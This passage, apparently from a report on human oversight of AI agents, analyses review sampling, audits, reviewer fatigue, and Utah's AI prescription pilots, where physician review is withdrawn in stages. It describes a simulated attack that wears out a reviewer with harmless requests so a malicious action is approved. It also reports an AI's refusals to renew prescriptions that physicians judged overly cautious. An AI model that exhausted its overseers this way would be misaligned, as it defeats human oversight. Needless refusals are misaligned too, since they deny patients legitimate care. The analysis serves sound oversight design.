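Reviewers may catch more errors if they see only the riskiest items. Suppose a filter sends them 1,000 of the newer agent's 10,000 items, including 32 of the 40 wrong ones. Errors now make up 3.2% of what the reviewers see, so assume the reviewers catch 80% of them, or about 26. Six errors get past the reviewers and another eight never reach them, so 14 escape. Reviewing all 10,000 items let 20 errors through and took ten times as long.

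Selective review doesn't need a very good filter. Under these assumptions, it catches more errors than full review if the filter finds more than 62.5% of them, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%.

The choice of items should also depend on how much harm an error would do. If *p* is the chance that an item is wrong, *d* the detection rate, *H* the harm from an escaped error and *c* the burden of a review, then reviewing the item is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *H* is greater than *c*. In Turan's scoring, letting the worst kind of action through counts 50 times as much as asking a person about a harmless one. With a perfect reviewer, asking is worthwhile for any action that has more than a 2% chance of being that bad. With a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors, the threshold rises to about 15%. Turan chose the factor of 50 rather than measuring it, but whatever the factor, fewer items are worth sending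 to worse reviewers. For actions between the two thresholds, the team has to find a better check or forbid the action.

Selective review leaves eight errors among 9,000 items that nobody looks at. A random audit of 450 of these items (5%) will contain 0.4 errors on average, so it directly protects hardly anyone, but it can show whether the filter has begun to fail. If the error rate is *p*, the chance of finding *n* correct items in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. An audit that finds no errors in 450 items therefore rules out an error rate above 0.7% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.2% takes 1,500 items without an error.

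These figures assume that auditors notice every error. Auditors who catch only 80% must check a quarter more items for the same assurance, so they should spend longer on each item than the reviewers do. The audit should also include items that reviewers have approved or rejected, and auditors should not see the reviewers' decisions.

### Limits for reviewers and for agents

The pharmacy studies don't support a particular limit on items per hour, so a team would have to find its own by testing reviewers with planted errors. The staffing a limit requires is easier to calculate. At 30 seconds per item, reviewing 10,000 items takes 12 people reviewing for seven hours each. With fewer people, either the agent has to wait or the queue will grow until somebody tells the reviewers to work faster.

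Limiting how many requests an agent may send can also protect against attacks. Turan simulated an attacker who tires the reviewer with harmless actions to get one malicious action approved. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time if the system asked the reviewer about 88% of routine actions. If it asked about only 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. The exact numbers depend on Turan's assumption about how quickly people tire. Pharmacy data are little help with such attacks, because technicians don't normally try to get errors past the pharmacist.

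Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise their own fatigue. Such training may help less than expected, since in Family's test pharmacists' ratings of their workload were unrelated to how many errors they caught. Mitchell and colleagues also repeat Bainbridge's 1983 warning that people who only supervise a machine lose the skills they need when it fails. Reviewers could keep these skills by doing some of the items themselves, but this takes time, and the evidence of skill loss among people who supervise AI agents is still preliminary.

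### Recording a judgement before the advice

Reviewers who see an AI's opinion first may anchor on it, and an agent's summary of its own work can have the same effect. To prevent this, reviewers could write down which files should have changed, or which customers should receive a message, before they open the summary. It isn't clear how much this would help, because the experiments with physicians and veterinary radiologists gave opposite results. Writing down expectations also takes time, so it probably makes sense only for risky items.

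A team can also use recorded first judgements to estimate how many errors both the person and an AI checker missed. Suppose the person catches *h* errors and the AI catches *a*, including *b* that the person also caught. If their misses are independent, the AI's detection rate is about *b*/*h*, and the total number of errors is about *a* × *h* / *b*. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many fish in the next catch are marked.

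The late-advice trial by Kim and colleagues can be used to test this method because the researchers knew the true number of wrong fills. Pharmacists caught 1,018 of them before seeing any advice, the AI caught 1,045, and both caught the same 950. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of 1,120 wrong fills, including 7 that both missed. The true total was 1,135, including 22 that both missed. The estimate was too low because the misses were not independent, so a team should treat such an estimate as a minimum.

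### Making release reversible

Some errors show up only after release, so it helps if the team can undo them. A mail system can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it, and a coding agent can work on a copy of the files. A company can release a change to 1% of its customers first. All three measures cause delay, and keeping copies takes storage.

Reviewers can then spend their time on actions that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's data, 0.8% of agents' actions seemed irreversible, or about 80 in 10,000. Spending five minutes on each of those 80 would take less than seven hours, compared with 83 hours to spend 30 seconds on each of the 10,000. But somebody has to identify the 80 correctly. An action may also have lasting effects even if it is technically reversible. For example, a public post that reveals a secret can be deleted, but people may have already read it.

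Reversibility also helps only once somebody notices the error, which took about a month at the pharmacy that put paroxetine in the promethazine cell.

### Utah's staged withdrawal of review

Nolla Health's acne pilot began on 5 October 2026 and will run for a year. A physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For roughly the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample each week.

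The company's own description, quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), differs in some details. In it, two physicians independently approve each of the first prescriptions. In the last stage, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month and every case that involves a side effect or that the AI refers to a clinician.

If all of the first 100 prescriptions are right, the error rate is probably below 3%, since (1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ is about 5%. But it may not be close to zero, because even a 2% error rate would give a 13% chance of 100 correct prescriptions in a row. The table gives the highest error rate consistent with different numbers of error-free cases, at 95% confidence.

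| Clean cases | If physicians notice every error | If physicians notice 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.30% |

Doctronic plans a larger sample for its renewal pilot. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians will review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. IT Brief UK instead describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The difference matters because the pilot covers about 190 drugs, and 250 patients spread evenly across them would mean only one or two per drug.

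According to ABC News, Nolla's requirements for moving to the next stage include 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If the 95% target applies to the first 100 prescriptions, Nolla could meet it with five disagreements, and the true disagreement rate could then be as high as about 10%. An AI with a disagreement rate of 8% would meet the target 18% of the time. One with a rate of 4%, roughly what the company reports from earlier cases, would miss it 21% of the time.

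Agreement is also a poor measure of safety if the physicians don't look closely. A physician who approves everything agrees with the AI 100% of the time, which helps the pilot advance. Planting some unsuitable prescriptions in the first stage would show whether physicians are checking closely enough to catch them.

Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). A set that large could reveal much rarer errors than the first 100 patients can, but only if someone established the right treatment for each case and the cases resemble those of the new patients.

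In the last stage, reviewers who check a 10% sample can catch at most about a tenth of the wrong prescriptions, and only after patients have received them. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, finding no errors in a month's sample again rules out only error rates above 3%. This level of checking may be acceptable for mild acne, since a patient can stop using a cream, but it would be harder to justify for a medicine that can do lasting damage within days.

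Changes to the software can also make earlier results obsolete. Doctronic's physicians considered 31% of the AI's refusals to renew a prescription overly cautious, and the company told Fierce Healthcare that it could adjust the system to approve more. The AI would then approve cases it used to refuse, and its record on earlier approvals would be weak evidence about them. The review should then start again, at least for those cases.

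Utah has not rushed to withdraw physician review so far, and seven months into the renewal partnership, physicians were still authorising every renewal. But many doctors object to the plan itself. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026), the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill calls for a fresh clinical assessment, for example of side effects and new drug interactions. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

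The figures from pharmacists' final checks can't settle this dispute, because the board is concerned with whether a medicine still suits the patient. Continuous review is better only if physicians notice unsuitable renewals. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often physicians working without AI approve unsuitable renewals with how often the AI does for similar patients.

### Who answers for an approval

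A pharmacist who initials a label takes legal responsibility for the prescription. An organisation may want to hold reviewers responsible in the same way for what they approve, even if they had little chance of finding an error. A reviewer who must approve 10,000 items in an eight-hour day has about three seconds for each. The manager who sets that pace and the developer who decides what the screen shows probably influence the miss rate more than the reviewer does. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who mostly lack the tools for it.

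Requiring a name is still useful. People may check more carefully if they know that others can trace a decision to them, and an injured customer has somebody to ask for an explanation. But the threat of punishment doesn't help reviewers when the information they need is missing from the screen. It may also discourage them from reporting errors they discover later.

Planted errors can help separate carelessness from bad working conditions. If most reviewers miss a planted error at the normal pace, missing it is weak evidence of negligence, and the organisation should change the queue. If one reviewer repeatedly approves an error that colleagues almost always catch, that reviewer has probably stopped looking. A useful record of a missed error therefore includes the reviewer's name, what the screen showed and how long the reviewer had.

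Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. The company may not use its terms of service to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, and it may not present the agreement as the state's endorsement.

Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic in the renewal pilot. According to IT Brief UK, the company has malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI. An insurer that pays for errors has a reason to ask how often they occur. But patients who never learn that a renewal was wrong can't claim compensation, so audits are still needed.

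Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies supply parts of an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes responsibility as spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, and concludes that none of them alone can ensure that an agent is reliable. Each may blame another when an error escapes. The organisation that runs the queue can reduce this risk by making one manager answerable for the escaped-error rate, with the power to slow the agent down, add reviewers or stop the release.
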